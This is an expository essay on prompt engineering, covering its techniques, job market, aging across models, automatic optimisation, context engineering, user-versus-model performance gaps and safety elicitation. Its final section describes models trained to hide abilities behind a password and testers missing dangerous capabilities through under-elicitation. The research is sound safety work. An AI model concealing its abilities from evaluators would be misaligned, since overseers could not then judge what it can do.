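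In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that examples helped much more on arithmetic and logic problems if they showed the working as well as the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Kojima and colleagues then found that the phrase "Let's think step-by-step" could bring out similar reasoning without any examples (Khan, 2025, *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*). The usual explanation is that a model writes its answer in small pieces and does a limited amount of computation for each one. If it has to begin with the final figure, it must do all the arithmetic while producing that first piece. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result when it produces the next piece, much as a person uses scrap paper.

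Other techniques included telling the model to act as an expert, breaking a problem into smaller ones, and taking the most common of several answers.

Small details could matter as much as any technique. *Ist Prompt Engineering tot?* (Januschewsky, 2026) cites work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of a prompt, and not its meaning, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. A format that worked well on one model also did not reliably work well on another. Database searchers had faced similar differences, since Dialog required a question mark where ORBIT required a colon, but they could learn these on a training course. Nobody could have written the equivalent course for language models in 2021, because the companies that made the models didn't know what worked either.

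### One question, three prompts

Khan tested three prompts on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. In one problem, a quarter of guests fail to turn up, so Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each guest she invites. She has invited 16 friends and each bag costs $2, so she needs 12 bags and will spend $24.

- **Plain:** the question and nothing else.
- **Step by step:** the question, then a request to think step by step, give the reasoning and state the answer clearly.
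- **Elaborate:** a statement that the model is "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", then four rules and the question. The model must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, use no outside common sense, show all its arithmetic, and put its answer after the words "Final Answer".

With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, worked out that only 12 of the 16 friends would come. It then multiplied by 0.75 again and got 9 bags and $18. With the elaborate prompt, it multiplied once and got $24. Khan had noticed that models often went wrong by making sensible-looking adjustments that the question didn't call for, and had written a rule to stop them. Prompt engineers typically worked this way, reading the failures, guessing the cause, adding or rewording an instruction, and testing again.

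### A job at up to $335,000

In March 2023, Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer & librarian" at $175,000 to $335,000 a year (Thier, 2023, *Someone with a 'hacker spirit' can earn over $300,000*, *Fortune*). Anthropic admitted the post was "a bit hard to hire for" because the field was less than two years old. It asked applicants to show that they had used a series of well-made prompts to get complex behaviour out of its model, Claude.

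The duties would have been familiar to a university librarian of the 1990s. In Anthropic's *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*, another copy of the advertisement with a higher salary, the person hired would find out what worked, build a searchable library of good prompts, write tutorials for customers and advise large companies directly. Anthropic was therefore hiring an expert partly to teach the skill to others. It also wanted a firm grasp of Python, a programming language, whereas Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, recalls that people at the time imagined a $200,000 job that needed no coding.

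Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2022 that people would not be doing prompt engineering in five years, because they would just tell computers what they wanted. In April 2025 he still cited prompt engineering as an example of a new kind of job that nobody could have imagined a few decades earlier.

### Counting the jobs

Searches for prompt engineering roles on Indeed, a large job site, peaked in April 2023, a month after the news about Anthropic's advertisement. Searches reflect job seekers' interest and are weak evidence of how many employers were hiring.

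On 7 April 2025, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025, *Prompt Engineer*) collected LinkedIn postings from 60 countries for prompt engineers and four established jobs (data scientist, data engineer, data analyst and machine learning engineer). After they removed duplicates, 72 of about 20,700 postings were for prompt engineers, less than 0.5%.

Vu and Oppenlaender argue that their one-day count was probably taken near the job's peak. Language models were part of everyday work by then, but agents that write and refine their own prompts only came into general use in late 2025. A count from one day can't confirm a peak, and job seekers' interest had peaked two years earlier. The count may also miss some of the work, since Vu and Oppenlaender left out the title "AI engineer" because employers use it for several different jobs, and some of those now include writing prompts.

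Vu and Oppenlaender's data show that the skill had spread further than the job. Postings for the four established jobs mentioned prompt engineering 285 times, about four times the number of postings for prompt engineers. They conclude that prompt engineering is a skill useful in many professions rather than a profession of its own. Summit, who designed Dialog, had wondered much the same about online searching.

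In 2025 Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering for the next 12 to 18 months, and prompt engineer came second from bottom, according to Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold*. Indeed's economist Allison Shrivastava told Fore that prompt engineering was a good skill to have but "not an entire title". Fore attributes the job's decline mainly to better models, which understand vague requests and can ask the user to clarify. Quint had complained in 2005 that no search engine attempted a reference interview, but by 2025 chatbots had begun to conduct them.

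It is hard to say how far the number of jobs has fallen. Januschewsky found three estimates of the decline in postings with this title, about 30%, 40% and 79%, but all came from blogs whose methods he couldn't check.

Meanwhile, more employers were asking for AI skills of some kind. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that 4.2% of US postings mentioned AI at the end of 2025. In Britain the share was 9.4% by late June 2026, up from about 2% in 2023, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. LinkedIn's 2026 figures, reported by CIO Dive, show that postings requiring AI literacy grew by more than 70% in a year.

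The newest figures suggest that employers are becoming choosier about the AI skills they ask for. In October 2026 Workday (2026), which sells staff-management software, published a report on hiring. *From 'AI Literacy' to Hands-On AI Skills* (Past the Bots, 2026) reports that demand for basic AI skills, such as simple prompting, peaked in January 2026 and then fell by 25%. Demand for hands-on skills, such as building tools and automating work, rose by 51% between September 2025 and July 2026.

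Data from the Australian job site SEEK seem to conflict with this. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that mentions of prompt engineering in SEEK advertisements rose by 150%, though the period is unclear. Both findings may be true, because the two companies cover different labour markets and sort skills differently. An employer that advertises for prompt engineering may want someone who can build a system, which Workday might count as a hands-on skill.

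The fall in demand for basic skills could mean that employers no longer need them or that employers now take them for granted, as they do typing. Either way, being able to prompt a chatbot no longer sets an applicant apart.

### Where prompt engineers still work

Korn Ferry notes that the companies that make language models still employ prompt engineers, while many other firms are moving theirs to other AI work. A more recent Anthropic advertisement, *Prompt Engineer, Claude Code*, offers up to $405,000 a year, more than the 2023 job. The job is to maintain the system prompts of Claude Code, the programming agent that Tay used to build a search system. System prompts are the standing instructions that Anthropic puts before anything the user types.

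Much of the work comes from new models. Each may respond differently to the same instructions, so the prompt engineer has to adjust the instructions and test the results "within days — not weeks". The engineer also writes a guide to each model's quirks, designs tests of its behaviour, reviews other people's prompt changes and takes charge when the agent misbehaves. Better models don't remove the need for this job, and frequent releases may increase it.

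A search intermediary at a university served one client at a time, so more clients meant more intermediaries, but Anthropic could double the number of Claude Code users without hiring another prompt engineer, because the same instructions apply to every user. The prompt engineer's job is closer to that of the few people at Lockheed who designed Dialog's commands.

The UK government's AI Safety Institute advertised for a senior prompt engineer in July 2024, with a salary of £65,000 to £135,000. According to Vu and Oppenlaender, the job involved drawing out what advanced models could do, for safety tests.

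### Old techniques on new models

Khan ran the three prompts on three OpenAI models, from the least to the most capable. The scores in the first three columns come from 100 problems, and those in the last column come from 1,317.

| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86% | 88% | 97% | 94.0% |
| Step by step | 91% | 93% | 99% | 96.4% |
| Elaborate | 93% | 97% | 97% | 94.0% |

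The elaborate prompt was the best of the three on both older models. On GPT-5 it did no better than the plain question and worse than the step-by-step request. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion" and traces it to the rule against common sense, which had kept GPT-4o from overthinking the gift bags but stopped GPT-5 from using its better grasp of English. One problem described a phone as "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 read this in the ordinary sense and answered two years. With the elaborate prompt, it added twice the age to the original year and answered three.

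The evidence for the elaborate prompt's earlier success is thin. Its lead over the step-by-step prompt on GPT-4o was four problems out of 100, and Khan ran each problem only once. The GPT-5 result on the full set is firmer, but it doesn't support the paper's title, because adding a simple request to reason step by step cut GPT-5's errors from 79 to 48.

In 2025, researchers at the Wharton business school tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, for their *Prompting Science Reports*. It added little accuracy to models that already reason before they answer, and it made them slower. Developers train these models, of which OpenAI's o1 was an early example, to write out their reasoning without being asked, so users get the effect of chain-of-thought prompting without needing to know the technique.

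*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from three companies by asking each to write Python functions and testing whether the code worked. The table shows how each technique changed the number of working functions, compared with a plain request. "Right and wrong reasoning" means that the prompt asked for steps and included examples of both correct and deliberately scrambled reasoning.

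| Model | Two examples | Step by step | Right and wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +10% | −1% | +8% |
| GPT-4o | +3% | −2% | +9% |
| Qwen2 7B | −6% | −3% | −5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +2% | −1% | +6% |
| Mistral 7B | +11% | +10% | +7% |
| Mistral Large | +12% | −4% | +12% |

Rudyk and colleagues conclude that techniques age differently across model families. OpenAI's newer model gained less from examples than its predecessor, while the newer version of Qwen, a Chinese model, gained more. The differences are small. GPT-4o produced about 83 working functions out of 195 with the plain request and 85 with examples. Mistral Large is also far bigger than Mistral 7B, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of age. And GPT-4o was more than two years old when the study appeared, so the study can't show how the best models of 2026 respond.

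Asking the model to think step by step nevertheless did worst, helping only one of the six models, while examples of right and wrong reasoning helped five. This may be because an example shows what the function should return in a particular case, whereas the instruction adds no information about the task. ChatGPT's Boolean queries had followed the same pattern.

### A newer model with one prompt

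Some techniques involve far more than wording. *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 systems that software researchers had presented at a leading conference that year. Many split a task among several agents, generated many answers and chose between them, or fed test results back to the model. The systems used models that were already out of date by the time of the conference. Salsabil and colleagues had a model read each paper and write a single prompt for the same task, then gave that prompt to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no tools and no second attempt.

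The single prompt beat 13 of the 35 systems outright. It beat another nine on some measures or some sets of problems, and lost to the remaining 13. That gives a range of

13 / 35 = 37% to 22 / 35 = 63%

of systems that a newer model could replace with almost no effort. In their introduction, Salsabil and colleagues give a more dramatic case from other people's work. AutoVerus, a system published in October 2025, used a team of specialised agents to prove that programs in the language Rust were correct. On a new set of problems released two months later, it solved 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one straightforward prompt, solved 81%.

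Whether a system kept its lead over the single prompt depended heavily on what it added to the model. All three systems that generated many candidate answers and picked the best lost to the single prompt, as did five of the nine that broke the reasoning into stages. One system that wrote Java got 62% of its problems right, against 79% for the single prompt. Four of the five systems that encoded specialist rules or procedures for a field kept their lead. So did four of the eight that gathered facts about the particular project, such as which parts of a program depend on which others, and only one of those eight lost outright. One system that translated queries between two kinds of database was right 98% of the time, compared with 62% for the single prompt.

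Salsabil and colleagues also tried adding a description of the original researchers' method to the prompt. Prompts with the description did better on 12 papers and prompts without it on 14, with mixed results on the rest. Describing a method did not replace what some of the systems did, such as analysing the code with a separate program.

Each comparison changed both the model and the method, setting an old system on an old model against a single prompt on Sonnet 4.6. For over a third of the systems, waiting for the next model gained more than the engineering had. The old systems weren't necessarily useless, because some might have beaten the single prompt if they had used Sonnet 4.6 too. But even if such engineering still adds a little, this is a serious problem for people who make a living from it.

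Even the single prompts all gave the model a role, a definition of the task, at least one worked example and a list of instructions. A prompt engineer of 2022 would have recognised every part, but a model now filled in the template.

### Software that writes prompts

Automatic prompt writing goes back some years. Januschewsky describes how Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi of the software company VMware tested 60 prompt variants on each of three open models, using school arithmetic problems. They found no consistent pattern in what helped, and even asking for step-by-step answers sometimes made the results worse. Prompts that the models improved themselves nearly always beat the best handmade ones, and took hours instead of days to produce.

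Suppose the hotel manager has marked 200 old comments as complaints or praise. An optimising program might work like this:

1. It asks a model to write 20 different prompts for the task.
2. It runs each prompt on 100 of the comments and counts the correct answers.
3. It keeps the best few and asks the model to write 20 new variations on them.
4. After five rounds, it checks the winner on the other 100 comments, in case the prompt only suits the ones used to choose it.

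This takes 20 × 100 × 5 = 10,000 runs. A person who took 30 seconds to run and mark each one would need about 83 hours.

Automatic Prompt Engineer, published in 2022, was an early program of this kind. With DSPy, a tool from Stanford University, a programmer specifies the inputs, the desired outputs and how to score them. The software then writes the instructions and picks the examples, and the programmer can run it again whenever the model changes. GEPA, from 2025, has a model read the records of failed attempts and describe what went wrong before it revises the prompt, so it needs fewer runs. These programs change only the text of the prompt, whereas AutoBool, the search system trained on PubMed, used scores to change the model itself.

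This takes over the part of the job that most resembled craft, trying one wording after another. The manager still has to mark the 200 comments, and some will be difficult, such as one from a guest who loved the receptionist and hated the lift. The program will look for a prompt that reproduces the manager's decisions, including careless ones. Other tasks are hard to score at all. Few people could write a formula for a good letter of condolence, so the program would have nothing reliable to optimise. Deciding what counts as a good result, like the reference interview, depends on knowing what the client wants.

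### From prompts to context

In June 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy began to speak of "context engineering" instead of "prompt engineering". According to Januschewsky, Karpathy argued that "prompt" makes people think of a short request typed into a chat. In a serious application, the builder has to fill the model's context window, all the text it can take into account at once, with the right information for the next step. The prompt is only part of that information, which also includes documents, descriptions of tools and the record of what has happened so far.

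Vishnyakova (2026), in *Context Engineering*, explains why agents made this necessary. A person using a chatbot decides what to include in each message, but an agent may take 20 to 50 steps without anyone making that decision. Suppose the hotel has an agent that handles refunds. It looks up the booking, receives a long file from the payment system, reads the refund policy, finds that a newer policy has replaced it, and drafts an email. Unless the harness removes the payment file and the old policy, both stay in the context window, and the agent may quote the wrong rule. Better wording in the initial prompt would not reliably prevent this.

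A context engineer decides what the harness should load at each step, what it summarises or deletes, and what one agent passes to another. Anthropic's published advice, which Januschewsky summarises, is to supply the smallest amount of information that makes the desired result most likely, because models get worse at finding details as the context fills up. Anthropic also recommends a few varied examples instead of a list of every exception, so the few-shot prompt of 2020 is still part of the job.

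Context engineering looks more durable than the older techniques, because it supplies things a model can't know, such as which refund policy is current. That fits the results of Salsabil and colleagues, who found that systems that brought in outside facts held up better than those that organised the model's reasoning. But Vishnyakova argues mostly from experience and vendors' designs, and doesn't measure how much a skilled context engineer adds. Researchers have measured the effect of harnesses on test scores, which is better evidence. Demand from companies has also been uneven. In the accounting firm KPMG's quarterly survey of about 130 US executives, the share deploying agents rose from 11% at the start of 2025 to 42% in the third quarter, then fell to 26% in the fourth.

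Users also don't see much of this work. When someone starts a research task in ChatGPT, OpenAI's software selects the information the model receives at each step, and Vishnyakova thinks most people assume that the model has just become smarter. A bank that builds its own agent to check customers' identities has no vendor to make those choices, so its staff or contractors must. Vishnyakova uses "operator", as distinct from "user", for the person who sets such an agent's goal, configures it and answers for the result.

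## 2024 to 2026: what ordinary users get from AI compared with practised ones

Most people who use AI have no operator to configure it. They open a chatbot, type a question and read the reply. Researchers can measure what these people miss by comparing how well a model solves a set of problems alone with how well people solve them using the model.

Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public in a randomised study. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%.

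Researchers testing a model on its own usually give it a case that a doctor has written out in full. Patients have to decide what to mention, and may leave out the one fact that matters because it seems unrelated to the problem.

### What patients leave out

In July 2026 Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT a one-line message from someone who was vomiting and thought it might be food poisoning. The reply recommended small sips of water and plain food such as toast, listed some warning signs, and ended with four questions, one of them about major medical conditions. Hua and colleagues imagined that the patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. Together with vomiting, stomach pain and strange breathing, a missed injection could mean diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. A patient who stopped reading before the questions would not have mentioned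 the missed injection.

They then wrote four cases that sounded harmless at first and tried each on one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 12 conversations. They repeated all 12 with a short instruction telling the model to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency of the case before giving advice, correct dangerous plans such as sleeping it off, send the patient to the right level of care, and write a summary for the patient to read to a clinician.

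| What happened | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Model corrected a dangerous plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

In these conversations, a script revealed the important facts whatever the model asked. Hua and colleagues also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient that answered only what it was asked. For the patient with a sore calf, the long car journey that pointed to a blood clot came out in all six runs. The vomiting patient's diabetes came out in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the scripted version, every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the missed insulin.

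So the models had the medical knowledge but often didn't ask the question that would have put it to use, even when instructed to ask questions first. Four cases with one run each can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that part of the 60-point gap comes from the model's side of the conversation. Doctors rely heavily on such questions. In a 1975 study that Hua and colleagues cite, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 of 80 new outpatients. Librarians used the reference interview for a similar purpose.

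### Novices in the laboratory and at a desk

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave people much more time. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and growing cells. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in summer 2025.

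Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 40% with AI and 19% without would finish, so with nine finishers in all it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did get further, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

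Part of the problem was that the models frequently gave wrong answers on a task that involved choosing and assembling pieces of DNA. Hong and colleagues also suspect that novices couldn't recognise a bad answer or didn't know what to ask next. Everyone had taken a four-hour class in using language models, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. People who used the models more were not noticeably more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

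AI helped novices a great deal with biology work done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, which made the odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high. Experts took four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

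But the models often did better still when they answered alone. The table gives scores out of 100 on four of the tests.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25 | 49 |
| LAB-Bench | 42 | 61 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41 | 41 on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 11 on average, 21 for the best |

The last row looks like evidence that a person and a model can do better together than the model alone, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam posted in full online, so the novices may have had help that didn't come from the model.

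About 83% of the novices with AI tried to check what the models told them. In this study, novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, although checking is normally good practice. People who don't know a subject have little to check an answer against and may reject a correct one because it sounds odd. The novices with AI also had a poor sense of when they were right. Those who said they were 100% confident scored about 45 on average.

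### People who know the subject

Doctors ought to be able to supply the right facts and recognise a good answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors using AI. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer, and they didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but they had no clear advantage over the AI alone.

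*First, do NOHARM* (2025) shows where some of the loss occurs. Doctors with GPT-5.4 gave modestly better advice on cases than doctors without it, but still scored below the best models working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with the assistant, and those who sent more messages did no better. Transcripts showed that the assistant had often made appropriate recommendations that the doctors left out of their answers. Had they included every recommendation, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than the assistant, because their own answers contained something the assistant's lacked.

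Trials with medical students gave different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked through cases of joint and immune disease. Those with AI ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a disease that inflames small blood vessels, 85.3% of the AI users were right and none of the other students were. But in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot with simulated emergencies, teams with AI were no faster or more accurate than teams without it. On 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with AI chose the wrong answer. Observers blamed poor prompts and too much trust in the model, but the study did not measure prompt quality. The results may differ because the rheumatology cases depended on knowledge of diseases,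 which a model can supply, while a trauma team has to describe a changing situation quickly.

Better models might have closed these gaps since, but no one appears to have repeated Bean and colleagues' trial with the models of late 2026. Trials with people take a long time to run and publish. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomised medical trial tested a model that was 21 months old by publication, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. The doctors' trials are the closest thing to a repeat. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in trials of models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4, but the trials used different cases and scoring, so we can't tell from them whether the gap has shrunk.

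### Half the gain from a better model

Users' habits can also limit how much they gain from an upgrade. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023, they showed each of 1,893 participants a target picture and gave them at least ten tries at writing a prompt that would reproduce it. They randomly assigned participants to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, to the newer DALL-E 3, or to DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 secretly rewriting their prompts.

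People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, by 0.0164 on a scale of similarity, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 again on DALL-E 3. Those old prompts scored 0.0084 higher on the new model. The remaining 0.0079 came from people writing prompts that suited it. That is

0.0084 / 0.0164 = 51%

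for the model, and almost all the rest for the prompts. The longer prompts gave no significant advantage when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2, which couldn't make use of the extra detail.

Both differences are small, about a fifth of the normal variation between attempts, and the estimate for the prompts is less certain because it compares different people. But the experiment does show learning, since the researchers assigned the programs at random and the participants adjusted within 25 minutes. The participants were not expert prompt engineers, so the experiment is better evidence that ordinary people can pick up the skill than that anyone needs a specialist.

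GPT-4's secret rewriting of prompts cut the gain by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. GPT-4 couldn't see the target, so it couldn't tell which details the user wanted. It often added details that weren't in the target or slightly changed what the person meant. Someone who just wanted an attractive picture might have liked the additions.

Jahani and colleagues also give a simple formula for what happens to skill as models improve. Suppose a model has capacity θ, a user has skill s, and the user puts in an amount of effort x. The quality of the result is

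Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

so each extra bit of effort helps less than the one before. If a unit of effort costs the user k, the user stops when more effort would cost more than it adds, and ends up with

Q = 1 − k / (θs)

Take k = 0.1, a beginner with skill 0.4 and a practised user with skill 0.8:

| | Older model (θ = 0.5) | Newer model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 50% | 75% |
| Practised user | 75% | 87.5% |
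| Gap | 25 points | 12.5 points |

With the newer model, the beginner does as well as the practised user did with the older one. The practised user still leads, but by half as much as before. The experiment fitted this pattern, with the weakest participants gaining most from DALL-E 3.

The formula assumes that users can see how good the result is and so decide when to stop. That was true with the pictures, because the target stayed on the screen. A patient asking about chest pain has no target to compare the answer with, and the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study had none either.

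### Practice or self-selection

If people learn to use AI by using it, long-standing users should do better than newcomers. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of conversations with Claude in February and compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, with Claude judging whether each conversation had succeeded. The lead was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, and about 4 when it also allowed for differences in the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation.

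These comparisons make it unlikely that experienced users did better only because they brought easier work. But people who signed up early may have been better from the start, and people who were doing badly may have left. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 70% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, for an average of 65%. If everyone in the less successful half leaves within six months, those who stay average 70%, and Anthropic would find a 5-point lead even though nobody had learned anything. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. Separating learning from selection would require following the same people from the day they signed up.

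Some of the lead probably comes from learning. The experienced users were more likely to work on a piece in several rounds and less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction, much as Jahani and colleagues' participants refined their prompts. The way they write may matter too. Anthropic's January 2026 report found that the education level of Claude's replies tended to match that of the user's message, so an engineer and a school-leaver who ask the same question may get different answers.

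Even if learning explains the whole lead of 3 to 5 points after six months or more, that lead is much smaller than the 60-point gap in Bean and colleagues' study. The two figures measure different things, and Claude's ratings of its own conversations are rough. But the comparison suggests that the gap would close slowly if that depended on the public becoming skilled.

### What a better interface can repair

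An interface can help most with people who leave out facts, because it can ask for them. According to a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, writing a prompt is unlike ordinary talk because people in conversation ask each other to clarify what they mean. Chatbots have since begun to ask questions too. ChatGPT did so in the food-poisoning example, but the problem there was that its questions came last.

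*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, compared two versions of a chatbot among 802 adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Both versions used Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their hidden instructions. One answered health questions as they came. The other asked about the patient's symptoms and history earlier in the conversation, explained what to expect, drew up questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

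Doctors who didn't know the purpose of the comparison rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, against 50.6% of the others. After the structured version, 73.8% of patients felt prepared, compared with 57.0% after the other version. The doctors rated only conversations that covered everything the patient had asked for, and more than 40% of patients in both groups stopped before that point. The study didn't measure whether anyone's health improved. Still, patients who used the structured version got better help without learning anything about prompting, because a few designers had put the procedure into the instructions. The library program at the University of Illinois did something similar in 1987 by having students enter their concepts and synonyms.

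People who ask for the wrong thing, or don't know what they can ask for, need a different kind of help. In *Prompt Interaction*, Marchionini describes a 2025 proposal by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman to let users select from options, as online shoppers filter shoes by size, colour and price. For a prompt, the options might include the intended reader, the length and the tone. Shneiderman expects users to discover possibilities they wouldn't have thought of, keep less in their heads, explore more freely and get more consistent results. Marchionini adds that these benefits are well established for search systems.

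The evidence for prompts is thinner. Microsoft's *Promptions helps make AI prompting more precise with dynamic UI controls* reports that 38 professionals reviewed designs with a fixed set of options. They found the options helpful, but the options couldn't adapt to the task. *Dynamic Prompt Middleware* (2024) describes a newer system that generates options to fit each request. The user types a prompt, a model suggests ways to refine it, and the answer changes whenever the user selects a different option. Unlike the secret rewriting in Jahani and colleagues' experiment, this leaves the choice with the user. Such options might also help with the cold start problem that Agarwal, Chen and colleagues describe, in which users don't know how to structure a request, begin with a vague prompt and lose time to trial and error.

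Options can remind people of details they forgot to specify, and an obvious button for adding a photograph might have helped some of Hong and colleagues' novices. Options are less useful to someone who has misunderstood the problem. If a patient writes that they have pulled a muscle, a program that bases its options on that message will probably offer choices about muscle pain. Only a question about recent travel or swelling would reveal the possible blood clot, and either a person must know to ask it or the model must raise it.

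Users' failure to recognise a good answer is the hardest problem to fix. The doctors with GPT-5.4 had the right recommendations on the screen and left them out. An interface could make doctors accept or reject each recommendation, which would at least prevent oversights, but it wouldn't help them decide which to accept. Designers couldn't rely on feedback from satisfied users to identify good answers either, because patients' ratings of their conversations in Tan and colleagues' study didn't correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings. Pushing people to accept more of the model's suggestions would have helped the doctors with GPT-5.4, and probably many of Zhang and colleagues' novices, but it wouldn't have helped the student trauma teams in the three scenarios where every team with AI got the answer wrong.

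## 2023 to 2026: drawing out a model's full ability in tests

If people get less from a model than it could offer, a patient may go without good advice, and safety testers may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can break into a company's network, and a new model fails all ten test exercises. The model may not know how to break in. Or it may have found the weak point every time but failed because the testers hadn't given it a way to run programs. In that case, a criminal who gave it one would soon discover the ability the testers had missed.

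Evaluators call this mistake under-elicitation, and a shortage of time makes it more likely. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, had only a short time to evaluate OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's warning that higher scores were probably possible "with more elicitation effort".

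### Prompts, tools, attempts and training

The UK government's AI Safety Institute, which was hiring a prompt engineer in 2024, now calls itself the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the ordinary ways to get more from a finished model. Testers can write prompts that make it plan or divide up the task, and give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They can also ask for several answers and choose the best, put the model in a scaffold (another word for a harness), or have several copies criticise one another's work.

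Prompt engineers were already using most of these methods, but Salsabil and colleagues found that a newer model given one prompt often did better. Safety testers can't switch to a newer model, because they have to judge the one in front of them, usually before its release, and start again when the next one arrives. A technique that is useful for only a year can therefore still be essential to them during that year.

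The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds at an exercise on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A tester who runs the exercise once will probably record a failure, but an attacker who tries ten times will probably get in. Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can see at once which one worked, as when breaking into a locked computer. Someone who gets ten different answers to a technical question and can't tell which is right gains much less.

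The most thorough method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the ability in question. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to draw those abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Because the researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, they knew what a perfect method would recover. Testers of a commercial model never know that, just as a searcher doesn't know how many relevant records a database holds. But a model trained to respond to a password may not resemble one whose abilities nobody has noticed yet. *The Elicitation Game* reports that people have sometimes found new abilities in models long after their release.

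Fine-tuning also needs access that ordinary customers may not have. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its harness. Testers need a model that will attempt the task, because a refusal shows little about ability.

### Measuring what a method adds

To find out what a method adds, testers run the model with and without it on the same tasks. As with the hotel manager's comments, they also have to keep some tasks aside for checking the result. Suppose a team has 200 security exercises and tunes its setup on half of them, with these invented results:

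| Setup | Solved, of the 100 used for tuning | Solved, of the other 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 20 | 20 |
| Plus a command line | 38 | 36 |
| Plus a rewritten prompt | 50 | 39 |

The command line helped about equally on both halves. The new prompt seemed to add 12 exercises, but it added only three on the untouched half, a gain that could be luck. A team that looked only at the first column would overrate its prompt writer.

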